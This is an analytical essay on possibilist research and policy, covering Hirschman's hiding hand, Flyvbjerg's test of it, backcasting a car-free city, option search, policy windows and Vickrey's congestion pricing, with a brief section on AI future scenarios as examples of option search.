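# Pursuing low-probability good outcomes: the case for and against possibilist research and policy

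## What possibilist research is

Possibilist research identifies desirable futures that people could reach, whether or not they are likely, and develops ways of reaching them. Suppose a policy team at a city planning institute believes that the city would be far better off without private cars. It has an idea for a reform that would remove them by 2040, and it puts the chance of adoption at 5%. The team has money for one more year of work and must decide whether to spend that year designing the reform, which would mean settling the bus routes, the exemptions for disabled residents and tradespeople, the compensation, and the order in which districts would change over. Someone who chose projects by forecast alone would probably drop the reform and look for one with better prospects. A possibilist would want to know more before deciding, and might well spend the year on the design.

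The word "possibilism" comes from Albert Hirschman, a German-born development economist, who opened his 1971 collection *A Bias for Hope* with an essay titled *Political Economics and Possibilism*. In it, he described the bent of his writings as an effort "to widen the limits of what is or is perceived to be possible". His biographer Alacevich considers this possibilism more a personal inclination than a clearly definable method (*In praise of possibility*, 2021).

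### Three kinds of work

The team could spend its year finding out whether a car-free city would be good, developing the steps that lead to it, or campaigning for it. People often fail to distinguish these activities when they argue about possibilism.

Identifying a good future can be worthwhile even if nobody ever plans how to reach it. The team might find that shops do well on streets without traffic, and that hospital staff on night shifts would face a two-hour journey home. Both findings would bear on decisions the council makes every year, about parking charges or closing a single street. The team might also find, after a few weeks' work, that the car-free city is worse than it looked, which would settle whether to pursue it.

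Planners often develop the steps by backcasting, which Hopster describes as outlining a desirable future and then working backwards to the pathways that could lead there. Starting from 2040, the team would ask how many passengers the buses must carry by 2038, which depots the city must have built by 2034, and what laws the national parliament must pass before any of that can begin. Such a design is useful even if nobody campaigns for the reform. It shows what the reform would cost, and it may reveal an impossible step. Another city or a later council may use it. Parts of it, such as the bus timetable, may also be useful for reforms that are much more likely to pass.

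Campaigning means winning over the people whose agreement the reform needs, and it uses up things other than research time, chiefly the team's standing and its allies' patience. The team could finish and publish the design and still judge a 5% chance too small to justify a campaign. Hirschman covered design and passage in separate books. Luca Meldolesi, in his introduction to the Hirschman anthology *How Reforms Should Be Passed* (2021), points out that *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958) offers governments a strategy, while *Journeys Toward Progress* (1963) addresses how to carry the desired policies through. Meldolesi regards the two books as parts of one construction, so he would not want them separated too sharply. But they address different questions, and Hirschman had a separate name, "reform-mongering", for the craft of getting reforms passed.

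The 5% estimate matters a lot to the decision about campaigning, less to the decision about design, and has almost no bearing on whether the car-free city would be good. It is also ambiguous. The team might mean the probability if it does nothing further, or the probability if the council has a finished design. The difference between those two probabilities is how much the year's work adds to the chance of a car-free city.

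### Probable, plausible, possible, feasible, desirable

People use these five adjectives loosely, and some disputes about possibilist research arise because two people mean different things by the same adjective. The table applies each one to the same example.

| Term | Meaning | What it claims about a city without private cars by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Present evidence gives reason to expect it | Car ownership is falling fast and a dated ban is already law, so the cars will most likely be gone |
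| Plausible | Credible enough to plan around | The bus operator has good reason to prepare for it, whether or not it expects it |
| Possible | Nothing that people know rules it out | No fact about transport, law or the residents excludes it |
| Feasible | Achievable by the people concerned if they tried | The council, the bus operator and the residents could bring it about if they set out to |
| Desirable | Valuable and ethically sound | The city would be a better place, even after counting the residents who lose by the change |

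Calling a future plausible is a weaker claim than calling it probable, and calling it possible is weaker still. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, draws the three categories as nested sets inside a cone that opens towards the future. He took the cone from a 1994 article by Hancock and Bezold, who had based it on Henchey's 1978 classification. For Voros, the probable is what is likely to happen, the plausible is what could happen on our current understanding of the world, and the possible is what might happen given knowledge that nobody has yet. His example of the possible is a warp drive. The University of Turku's *Time and Possibility* (2023) defines possible futures somewhat more strictly, as those that either do not contradict what we know or follow from coherent and fairly credible assumptions. Futures that meet neither condition may still be conceivable, meaning that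 people can reason about them coherently. The car-free city needs no new science, so the choice between the two definitions hardly affects it.

The car-free city, at 5%, is not probable, but it may or may not be plausible. That depends on whether credible assumptions lead to it, and there is no agreed percentage below which planning becomes pointless. Engineers, for example, design flood defences for water levels they expect once in a century. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, also distinguished the plausible from the probable in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group presents the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and thinks it "plausible enough to aim for".

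Feasibility concerns what people are able to do, so a future can be feasible without being probable. If the council and residents could clear the streets of cars by 2040 but do not intend to try, the car-free city is feasible but very unlikely. Some would not call it feasible, because they think political will, the readiness of those in power to accept a policy's drawbacks, limits what a city can do just as its budget does.

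The two futures scholars disagree about whether a desirable future must be possible. In the University of Turku essay, it must be, since otherwise it becomes an obsolete utopia. Voros allows people to prefer any class of future they can imagine, including those they consider preposterous. Possibilist research aims at futures that are both desirable and reachable, so its finished products should meet the Turku condition. Voros's looser usage better fits the early stage of the work, when a team has described something it wants but does not yet know whether it is reachable.

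All these labels are judgements made at a particular date, and they change. Voros's standard example is the 1969 Moon landing, which passed through most of his categories, starting at preposterous, before it became history. The labels also depend on how far ahead a claim reaches. The Turku essay argues that plausible futures become scarcer at more distant dates, and eventually run out, because there are fewer credible assumptions to base them on. A catastrophe could also narrow what is possible. The essay therefore rejects two ideas that the cone seems to imply, that every class of future exists at every date and that the range of possibilities widens with time. Its example comes from particle physics, where a new collider within some decades may be plausible, but nobody can say anything plausible about what follows it. The essay recommends choosing the kind of possibility first and letting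 that determine the date. For the planning team, this means that "car-free by 2040" can be a plausible or an implausible claim, whereas "car-free by 2200" may be neither, for lack of credible assumptions to reason from.

### Other meanings of the word

Possibility theory is a branch of mathematics that grades how surprising an event would be. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, traces it to Shackle's work on "potential surprise" in economics in the 1950s and Zadeh's work on fuzzy theory in the 1970s. He recommends it to long-range planners who are asked for probabilities. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which published emissions scenarios without likelihoods in 2000 and used them to report a range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C for warming over the century. Critics complained that users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally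 likely. Defenders replied that nobody had a sound way of assigning probabilities to events so far off. Ha-Duong argues that precise probabilities suggest a precision planners lack, but also that scenarios without probabilities can draw unjustified attention to the extremes.

The theory gives each future a number between 0, for impossible, and 1, for wholly unsurprising. On an exhaustive list at least one future must score 1, and several may. Planners might list three outcomes for 2040, with these scores: most households still own a car (1), only the city centre is car-free (0.6), the whole city is car-free (0.05). A set of futures scores as high as its least surprising member, so for any two sets S and T the rule is

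Π(S ∪ T) = max(Π(S), Π(T)),

where Π stands for the degree of possibility. "At least the centre is car-free" therefore scores 0.6, where probabilities would have added up to 0.65.

Ha-Duong reads each score as a ceiling on a probability. The 0.05 for the whole city then means that its probability is between zero and 5%, which is a weaker statement than the team's own estimate of 5%. The ceilings also imply floors. If "at least the centre is car-free" has a probability of at most 60%, continued car ownership must have a probability of at least 40%, and this floor is called the necessity of the outcome. Continued car ownership scores 1 and a car-free centre scores 0.6, but continued car ownership is not necessarily more probable, because probabilities of 40% and 60% would fit every ceiling on the list. The scores also don't measure whether a future is good, so a planner could use them to grade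 disasters too.

In ethics, possibilists hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she could perform over her life, while actualists hold that her obligation depends partly on what she would in fact do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019). Possibilist research doesn't require accepting the ethical thesis. An actualist could spend a year on the car-free city because she thinks the council would adopt a good design once it had one. Possibilism in metaphysics, which has no bearing on policy, is the doctrine that merely possible things exist in some sense alongside actual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) illustrates it with the children Wittgenstein could have had but did not.

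Sociologist Lee Clarke's "possibilistic thinking" is more closely related. It means concentrating on how much an event would matter and setting aside how likely it is, and security planners apply it mainly to threats. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, credit it with exposing gaps that planners had missed, such as the shortage of spare hospital capacity revealed by an American smallpox exercise in 2001. They also warn that a few exotic scenarios can crowd out more common dangers. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, assumed a surprise attack on the United States in 1960, when such an attack was highly unlikely. Possibilist researchers look for good outcomes and do not have to ignore probabilities, though a critic may suspect that they too are prone to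 giving exotic scenarios too much attention.

### The positions and what divides them

Defenders of possibilist research argue that forecasts overlook workable paths, so someone has to search for them deliberately. They add that governments can only adopt proposals that exist, so the design work must come before the policy window, the short period when a problem, a proposal and political support coincide. Nikolova and Todorova argue that it can be reasonable to consider futures that politicians dismiss as remote and implausible. The University of Toronto's *Pursuing a Passion for the Possible* makes the related argument that a single-minded focus on explanation in social science risks "a paralysis of the will".

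Some critics object mainly that people who work for a year on a reform with a 5% chance of success could have worked on a likelier one. Others think that such proposals rely on cooperation that will not come. Another worry is that an attractive plan may mislead the public about how near the good outcome is.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as feasible, especially whether a reform is infeasible when people could carry it out but refuse to. It also depends on how to weigh a large gain against a small chance of getting it. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, but not everyone trusts it when the probabilities are very small. The two sides also disagree about whether publishing a hopeful proposal makes its adoption more likely, less likely, or neither.

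## The case for searching beyond the likely options

Economists and political scientists mostly look for regularities, such as the conditions that usually precede growth or the order in which reforms usually come. Hirschman did not object to that work, but he thought it was incomplete. If a country carries out land reform in an unusual order and with unlikely allies, researchers studying the usual order tend to set it aside as an outlier. In *Political Economics and Possibilism*, he wanted some social scientists to study such cases closely and use them to look for other things people could do.

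Hirschman did not claim that such sequences are common. In a 1963 line that Alacevich (2016) uses as an epigraph in *Albert O. Hirschman*, he compared reformers to a chess player who fights on when he has "objectively" lost and "occasionally goes on to win". According to The Society Pages, he also assumed that reformers face powerful resistance and work within defective institutions, since otherwise somebody would already have solved the problem. If so, many worthwhile reforms will look unpromising at the start. That is a reason not to drop a reform merely because its forecast is poor, but it is not evidence that any particular reform can succeed.

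### Prerequisites, obstacles and side effects

Development economists of Hirschman's day often listed prerequisites for growth, including a class of people willing to take risks. Hirschman (1967), in *The principle of the hiding hand*, argued that cautious officials who stumble into a risky project and get through it become less cautious, so a project can create the risk-takers it was thought to require. An analyst who checks for prerequisites may predict well most of the time and still miss this route, because the country lacks risk-takers at the start.

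His main case was a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh). The state's industrial development corporation planned the mill to use the bamboo forests upstream, and it opened in 1953. Soon after private managers took over in 1959, the bamboo flowered, which it does once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. This variety had supplied about 85% of the mill's raw material. The planners had known that flowering kills the plant, but not that the dead stems would fall apart on the way down the river, or that new shoots would need several years to reach a usable size.

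The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. They then set up an organisation to buy bamboo from villages across East Pakistan, where the waterways made bulky cargo cheap to move. They also cut other timber in the hills and started research on faster-growing species, with permission to plant an experimental area of six square miles. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended, in which case the obstacle would have helped it.

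The San Lorenzo irrigation project in northern Peru had an unintended effect that Hirschman considered good. Political changes and second thoughts about what kind of farming to promote badly delayed the project, but those second thoughts also led officials to use it to divide land into small, viable family farms, with credit and technical help for farmers who had owned no land. According to Hirschman, the project also trained administrators who could do the same elsewhere in Peru. A forecast of the original scheme's costs and harvests would have left out these effects.

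If Hirschman described the cases correctly, they show that such turns can happen. His account of the mill is doubtful. When he wrote, part of its new supply existed only as a research programme and a set of plans, and the management scholar Lavagnon Ika, who otherwise defends him, has called the mill "a disastrous development failure". In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) quotes that verdict and adds that several other projects on Hirschman's list of successes failed soon after he finished his study.

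### The hiding hand

Hirschman drew a more general idea from these projects, arguing that people underestimate how well they will cope with trouble because they cannot foresee their own creative solutions. If they saw all the trouble in advance, they would turn down projects they could have completed, so it helps if they underestimate the trouble too. He called whatever conceals the trouble the "hiding hand", a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand.

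Suppose planners expect a mill to cost 100 and return 120. They build it, and it costs 150 because of difficulties they did not foresee, but returns 180 because of solutions they had not thought of. They come out 30 ahead. If they had foreseen only the difficulties, they would have expected to lose 30 and rejected the project.

Managers fight hardest for a project once they have sunk money and prestige into it, so early trouble may kill a project that would have survived the same trouble later. Hirschman compared two British colonial ventures in East Africa that met similar financial difficulties. The administrators abandoned the Groundnut Scheme after a few years. At the Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda, the expected industrial boom never came, so the electricity board built transmission lines and sold the power to Kenya and to smaller towns. Hirschman conceded that the original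 investment might still deserve "a poor mark" in hindsight, even though the station survived. He concluded from the comparison that projects whose problems will show early should go to agencies with a long-term commitment to them, and should grow gradually from a pilot.

Hirschman also described how promoters deliberately hide difficulties. Some present a new scheme as a copy of one that has worked abroad, as the promoters of river valley schemes from Brazil to Iran did when they invoked the Tennessee Valley Authority. Others draw up a comprehensive programme with dozens of recommendations, which gives the impression that experts have already found the answers. He thought such a programme often covered up ignorance of what would work. Possibilist researchers who write long, detailed plans might take that as a warning.

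Hirschman was less enthusiastic about ignorance than the essay's reputation suggests. He called the hiding hand a "crutch" for people who have not yet learned to judge risks, said relying on it makes failures more likely, and hoped people would soon learn to do without it. He also noted that promoters exaggerate benefits at least as often as they understate costs, and that the two errors together had often led to disaster.

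### Flyvbjerg's test

Critics had complained about the hiding hand for decades, but nobody had tested it on a large sample until Bent Flyvbjerg did so in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), using records of 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects at Oxford, divided each project's actual construction cost by the cost estimated when the decision to build was made. He also divided actual benefits by estimated benefits, measuring them by use in the first year or as near to it as he could get, such as passengers on a railway or power from a dam. He reasoned that if the hiding hand were typical, the benefit ratio should on average exceed the cost ratio.

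| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ estimated cost | Actual benefit ÷ estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 |

The average project cost 39% more than planned and delivered 10% less. Average benefits fell short of the forecast in all eight project types, so they did not make up for the extra cost in any of them. If the hiding hand were typical, the chance of a gap this large would be below one in ten thousand. If the imaginary mill had followed these averages, it would have cost 139 and returned 108.

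Flyvbjerg also sorted individual projects into two groups. In about a fifth of them, such as Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs ran 45% over and benefits 90% over, benefits overran by more than costs did. He assigned the other four fifths to what Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, identify as the planning fallacy on a grand scale, in which planners are too hopeful about both the difficulties and the results. He later described the 80% as a finding about all 2,062 projects, but sorting a project requires the ratios of actual to forecast cost and benefit, and he had both for only 327. Those 327 look much like the rest, with average ratios of 1.53 for cost and 0.89 for benefit, so it is probably still true that most of the projects belong in the second group.

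He then tested Hirschman's expectation that people would get better at judging risk, which should make overruns shrink over the decades. In the largest samples, cost overruns showed no trend, and benefits fell further behind forecasts by about half a percent a year. In the 327 projects with data on both, cost overruns fell by about half a percent a year, while benefits stayed flat relative to forecasts. I think this is a weaker test than the one on costs and benefits, because Hirschman wrote about officials who learn from a project they have lived through, and a worldwide average over 60 or 80 years mixes them with officials who are starting afresh.

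Flyvbjerg's remaining objection was to Hirschman's methods. Hirschman had visited 11 projects financed by the World Bank. His biographer Jeremy Adelman found in the field notes that project managers kept telling Hirschman their projects had failed. Hirschman admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes, but he did not tell his readers. A sample of successes can show that they happen, but not how often.

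### The replies

Hirschman did not clearly say that the happy outcome was typical. Flyvbjerg's case rests partly on a sentence in the book version, where people "typically" plunge into tasks because the tasks look easier than they are. In the magazine version they are only "apt to". Both versions of the sentence explain why people start, and Flyvbjerg's own cost figures fit that explanation rather well. In the magazine essay, Hirschman claims only that people then attack the difficulties "and sometimes even succeed". But he also suggested that he had found "a general principle of action", and he wrote that we "necessarily" underestimate our creativity. A reader could fairly take him to mean that the two underestimates usually cancel out, and the data contradict that.

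Lepenies (2018) rejects the test itself because he considers a large statistical sample the wrong tool for judging qualitative scholarship. Adelman and Sunstein had told Flyvbjerg something similar before he published, and Sunstein compared Hirschman to a novelist who notices mechanisms other people have missed. Defending the hiding hand this way protects it from refutation, but only by giving up any claim about how often it works, which someone deciding whether to start a project needs to know.

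Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accepted that Hirschman's idea could be tested but disputed Flyvbjerg's measure. Flyvbjerg had counted narrow costs and early benefits, leaving out the unintended effects and problem-solving that Hirschman cared about. Ika instead assessed a project's management separately from its eventual success. A project that ran over budget but eventually succeeded would show the hiding hand, and one that was badly managed and also failed would show the planning fallacy. In a survey covering 161 World Bank projects, he found the hiding hand in 13% and the planning fallacy in 3.1%.

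Flyvbjerg replied that Ika had relied on the memories of project supervisors, who have reasons to remember their projects favorably. Ika had also counted scores of 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so even random answers would yield more successes than failures. The scoring does favor success, but this explains only a little of the result. If supervisors had scored both questions at random, 24% of projects would have shown the hiding hand and 18% the planning fallacy, a ratio of four to three, whereas Ika found about four to one. The reliance on supervisors' memories is a more serious problem. Even on Ika's figures, only about one project in eight showed the hiding hand.

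Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, defended Hirschman partly by arguing that one project can set off others. Flyvbjerg replied by citing a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that positive wider impacts, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20% to a project's benefits. Adding 20% to Flyvbjerg's average would raise it from 0.90 to 1.08, still far below 1.39. But Vickerman was writing about transport, so his figures don't measure the value to Peru of having administrators who knew how to settle landless farmers, and nobody in the exchange estimated it.

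The most useful later study is Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins's *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (2023). They examined 43 dams and valued each by the cost of generating the same electricity from fossil fuels over 40 years, so their estimates don't rely on first-year figures or supervisors' memories. Fourteen dams (33%) ran well over budget but still produced a net gain, while nine (21%) ran over budget and produced a loss. The first group gained $11.3 billion in total, and the second lost $2.3 billion, mostly on one dam in Colombia.

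These results favour Hirschman less than they seem to. The paper credits the hiding hand with every dam that went over budget but whose benefits still exceeded its costs. A dam can achieve that without any creative rescue if its expected benefits were large enough from the start. In the paper's figures, only seven of the 43 dams (16%) had both a cost overrun of more than 10% and benefits that exceeded the forecast by a larger percentage, which is close to Flyvbjerg's figure of a fifth. The paper's comparison of average overruns doesn't support Hirschman either, because it averages costs only over the dams whose costs exceeded the forecast, and benefits only over the dams whose benefits did.

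Still, the study shows a limit of Flyvbjerg's measure, since a project can be worthwhile even if its benefits fall short of the forecast. If planners had expected a return of 200 on a cost of 100, Flyvbjerg's averages would give them 180 for 139, which is still a net gain. About three quarters of the dams produced a net gain. Hirschman's argument depends most on how many good projects planners would have refused if they had known the true costs, and none of the studies measured this.

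### What remains of the argument

Flyvbjerg and his critics now agree that the hiding hand exists and that it would be useful to know when it works. But it has proved a poor reason to start a project and trust that ingenuity will solve the problems. Anyone planning a bus network or a tramway, whether a minister or a possibilist, should expect it to cost more and attract fewer passengers than first estimated.

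The rest of Hirschman's argument does not depend on ignorance. Prerequisites can follow a change, and obstacles can prompt useful inventions, even if neither happens in most projects. The example of the imaginary mill suggests that looking for solutions beforehand is better than hiding the difficulties. Planners who knew about both the difficulties and the solutions would also build the mill, for the same gain of 30, and they would reject a mill whose difficulties had no solution. At Karnaphuli, someone could have asked before 1953 what else the mill could pulp. Psychologists and management researchers have studied whether people are good at asking such questions.

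### How many options people miss

In *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance*, the psychologist Charles Gettys and colleagues (1987) asked people to propose actions for open-ended problems, such as a shortage of parking at their university, and compared each person's list with everyone's pooled answers. Participants missed many of the good options that others had found, and they overestimated how complete their own lists were. The overestimate matters because people who think their lists are complete have no reason to keep looking.

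One cause may be that people overlook some of their own aims. In *Generating Objectives*, Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney (2008) asked participants to list what mattered to them in a decision and then showed them a longer list to choose from. In three studies, participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they rated the forgotten ones almost as important as those they had listed. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Johannes Siebert and Keeney (2015) found that people produced more and better alternatives when prompted with objectives.

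The planning team from the car-free city could find more options by going through its objectives one at a time. If its members ask only how to get rid of private cars, they will probably think of bans, charges and buses. Asking how a nurse could get home within 40 minutes at three in the morning may lead them to a hospital shuttle, shared taxis or staff flats near the wards.

The researchers in the prompting experiments controlled who saw which objectives, so the difference can be attributed to the prompts. But the experiments measured how good people judged the ideas to be at the time, not how the ideas turned out over the following years.

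Evidence about actual outcomes comes mainly from Paul Nutt's studies of decision-making in organisations. *Surprising but True* (1999) covers 356 decisions made in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada. About half of the decisions failed. Nutt linked the failures to managers who imposed a solution or limited the search for alternatives. Managers who set objectives and searched without restriction succeeded more often.

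This is a correlation, and other explanations are easy to think of. A crisis may leave a manager time for only one option and also make failure more likely. A capable manager may both search widely and carry things out well. Nutt's findings fit the view that a wider search leads to better decisions, and the experiments make that view more believable by showing how much people overlook, but nobody has randomly assigned real organisations to consider one option or five. The findings are also weak evidence about very unlikely options, because Nutt's managers were choosing among things their organisations could simply decide to do.

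### Backcasting a car-free city

Prompting with objectives only produces ideas, while backcasting shows how they fit together over time. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982 while working on energy planning. Forecasts in that field tended to extend existing trends in demand, so they left out futures in which people used much less energy.

Suppose the residents of the car-free city now make 400,000 car trips a day. The team assumes that by 2040 walking, cycling and the existing trains could take 160,000 of them, which leaves 240,000 for buses. If a tenth of those fall in the busiest hour, the buses must carry 24,000 extra passengers in that hour. A bus that makes two runs in the hour with 60 people on each carries 120, so the city needs 200 more buses. They must be running by 2038 so that residents can try the service before they give up their cars.

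Existing depots have room for only 50 of those buses, so the city must build a depot for the other 150 by 2034, when the first deliveries arrive. Buying the land, getting permission and building will take six years, so the city must start by 2028. The bus operator cannot borrow the money until parliament has given cities the power to close streets to private cars, so that law must also pass by 2028. The team has worked back from a distant and rather vague goal to a law that somebody would have to draft almost at once.

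Suppose next that parliament will not take up transport law before 2031. The plan then fails, and a forecaster might stop there. The team instead looks for another way to house 150 buses. The city already owns large car parks. One district with good train connections could give up its cars first, through a voluntary scheme that needs no new law. Its car park could then house the buses for the next district, whose car park could house the buses for the one after that. Making part of the city car-free would therefore provide the depot space that had seemed to be a prerequisite.

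That sequence shows how backcasting can go wrong. Working backwards produces a list of prerequisites, and Hirschman spent much of his career arguing that such lists are often mistaken. A team that treats its first chain as the only one may wrongly conclude that a future is unreachable. The chain is more useful for finding the weakest step, so that the team can look for a way round it. The team also cannot learn from the chain whether the residents of the first district would volunteer.

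### Option search in writing about AI

A few writers on advanced AI work similarly. In his essay series *AI Prospects*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single powerful agent with its own goals, because people who start from that picture will consider only the options that make sense within it, chiefly controlling the agent or stopping anyone from building it. He instead pictures AI as a growing stock of services that people can combine for particular tasks. He then asks what people could do with far more capacity to design and build things, including defences and means of verification that are impractical today.

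One of Drexler's arguments concerns rivalry, which many people treat as a fixed obstacle to cooperation. Suppose two states hold 50 units of wealth each, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. At present, seizing everything would give a state one doubling. If cooperation with advanced AI could multiply total wealth a hundredfold, an equal share would be worth 5,000, which is between six and seven doublings, and seizing the rest would add just one more. When conflict puts the larger gain at risk, a state with these preferences has good reason to share. But states may care more about their rank than their wealth, or may not trust the other side to keep the bargain. Drexler has identified an option that people overlook if they assume the stakes stay the same, but he has not shown that governments will take it.

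In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, published *AI Pathways*, two scenarios that run to 2035. The institute objects that public discussion treats a race towards ever more general and autonomous AI as the only path, and the scenarios describe alternatives. In the first, societies hold back from highly autonomous general systems and focus on powerful AI tools that people direct, in fields such as science and medicine. The second is based on "d/acc", an idea of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that people should speed up defensive and decentralised technologies in particular. The institute presents both scenarios as possibilities to explore, not as forecasts.

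Having two destinations lets a reader compare them and notice steps that would help with both, such as better defence against cyberattacks. But a vivid scenario may seem more likely than it is, because each step follows naturally from the last and the reader forgets how many there are. If a story depends on ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance of the whole story is about 35%. This problem applies to gloomy scenarios as well as to *AI 2040*.

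### When to stop looking

A team that spends its year listing options will have no time left to design any of them. Extra options also bring diminishing returns. Suppose that the value of each idea is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and that the team can tell which of its ideas is best. The expected value of its best idea is 50 with one idea, about 67 with two, and 75 with three. The tenth idea raises that value by less than one point. If finding and checking each idea takes effort that the team values at two points, it should stop after six.

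The calculation shows why the first few alternatives matter most, which is consistent with Nutt's complaint about managers who consider only one. It also shows that the team should search for much longer if ideas range in value from 0 to 10,000 and checking each one still subtracts two points. Possibilists tend to believe they are in this kind of situation, where most ideas are worth little and a few would be worth a great deal. Deciding how to fund such a search in stages requires weighing improbable gains.

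But a team can seldom tell which idea is best. It has only estimates, some of them too high, and the longer the list, the more likely the top idea is to rank first because of an error in its favour. Such errors may partly explain the overruns Flyvbjerg documented, if governments tend to approve the projects whose estimates look best. A team with a long list therefore needs to check its favourites more carefully than a team with a short one.

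Another worry is choice overload, where people faced with many options choose badly or not at all. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper made it famous in 2000 with a tasting stall in a grocery shop. About 30% of the customers who stopped at a display of six jams bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. Later experiments gave mixed results. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 of them in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect close to zero, with wide variation between experiments.

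Shoppers picking a jam are a poor model for a planning team, which can sort its options over several months before anyone has to choose. The council is more like the shoppers, because it has only an afternoon, and a list of 24 schemes might well lead it to put off the decision. The team can search widely and still bring the council three schemes, as long as it records the other 21 and why it left them out. It needs that record because a scheme that fails today for lack of a depot may work once the first car park is empty.

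## The case for preparing proposals before they can be adopted

A team that keeps a record of its rejected schemes is betting that circumstances will change. The economist Milton Friedman thought this was the main reason to develop policies that no government yet wanted. No national publication reviewed his *Capitalism and Freedom* when it appeared in 1962, although it had sold 400,000 copies by the time of the 1982 edition, according to Law & Liberty's *Capitalism and Freedom: A Poor Part Won Out*. In the preface to that edition, Friedman wrote that events had changed people's minds more than books had, but that a book could keep an option open until somebody needed it. In later remarks published by the Dallas Fed, he gave the collapse of the Soviet Union most of the credit for changing minds.

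Friedman argued that governments keep existing arrangements out of inertia and change them only in a crisis, real or perceived. Their response then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He therefore thought that people who want a different policy should work it out in advance and keep it available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

Suppose a fuel shortage in 2033 empties the roads of the city that might go car-free, and the council wants a new transport plan within two months. The plan requires counting bus passengers, drafting exemptions for disabled residents and finding depot space, and nobody can do all of this in that time. If the planning team finished its design years earlier, the council can use it. Otherwise the council will probably choose something simpler, or whatever another group has ready.

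Friedman claimed here both that only crises bring change and that officials under pressure choose from options that already exist. One claim could be true without the other.

### How policy windows open

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon conducted about 250 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, asking which issues were getting attention and why. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a worsening statistic. In the policy stream, specialists in universities, ministries and legislative offices circulate and revise proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

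DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that policy windows, the periods when advocates can join problems, proposals and politics, are often brief. A window can open because a problem becomes urgent or because politics changes, for instance when a new party takes office. People Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs" then attach a proposal to the problem and press it on politicians. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter or when attention shifts to other issues.

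Proposals develop more slowly than attention shifts, a contrast that Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) take from Kingdon. In the slow process, which Kingdon called "softening", specialists publish an idea, others attack it, and its supporters change the parts that do not hold up. To last, a proposal has to look workable to the people who would run it, fit the values of the specialists, and have a cost that politicians and the public might accept. Each of these can take years to establish. A proposal first written when the opportunity to adopt it arises has not been through this process.

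A finished proposal may never be adopted, since most policy windows close before anyone can use them, as Cairney and Zahariadis note. It may also lose to a worse one. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines successful adoption as the selection of one idea among competing alternatives.

Unlike Friedman's account, Kingdon's allows for windows that have nothing to do with a crisis. Elections and the renewal of expiring laws happen on known dates, so a team can sometimes prepare for a particular month. One weakness of the model is that it is much easier to apply after a reform has passed, when an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some political support, and say that they came together.

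### Vickrey's road charges

Congestion pricing is a good test because the proposal is old and several cities eventually tried it. A driver who joins a crowded road delays everyone behind her but bears only her own delay, so more people drive than would if they had to pay for the delay they cause others. A charge that rises with crowding can correct this.

William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University, first applied the principle to the New York subway. In 1951, while serving on a committee reviewing the city's management, he proposed fares that would vary with distance and time of day (Columbia University Libraries, 2024). Elected officials thought the idea risky, and the technology was not ready, according to the introduction to his *Principles of Efficient Congestion Pricing* (1992). He extended the principle to roads in his 1959 *Statement to the Joint Committee on Washington, DC,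 Metropolitan Problems* (reprinted in an economics journal in 1994).

By the time of *Pricing as a Tool in Coordination of Local Transportation* (1965), he had worked out much of the practical detail. Each car would carry an identification unit. Scanners at zone boundaries would record the car and the time, and a central computer would send the owner an itemised bill. He estimated that the scanning and processing equipment would cost no more than about $20 per car, and the unit itself a similar amount. He also listed other ways to identify a car, including photographs of number plates. He thought the hardest part would be equipping all the cars at once.

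Vickrey predicted that adoption "will not come easily", because the scheme was new and many organisations were committed to existing trends. He concluded that its advocates had to spell out the costs and benefits in considerable detail. He then set out the studies they would need, which covered the costs and benefits in present traffic, the traffic that charges would produce, the roads a city would need with and without charges, and the expense of the charging equipment. Most of the data for these studies did not yet exist.

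The Los Angeles Times' *William Vickrey* describes Vickrey as a lone voice for road pricing in the 1950s. By 1965, others were studying it too. That year he cited the British economist Gabriel Roth's estimates of a suitable charge for Cambridge and reported that the town was a serious candidate for an experiment. A British government panel under Reuben Smeed had published a study of road pricing in 1964.

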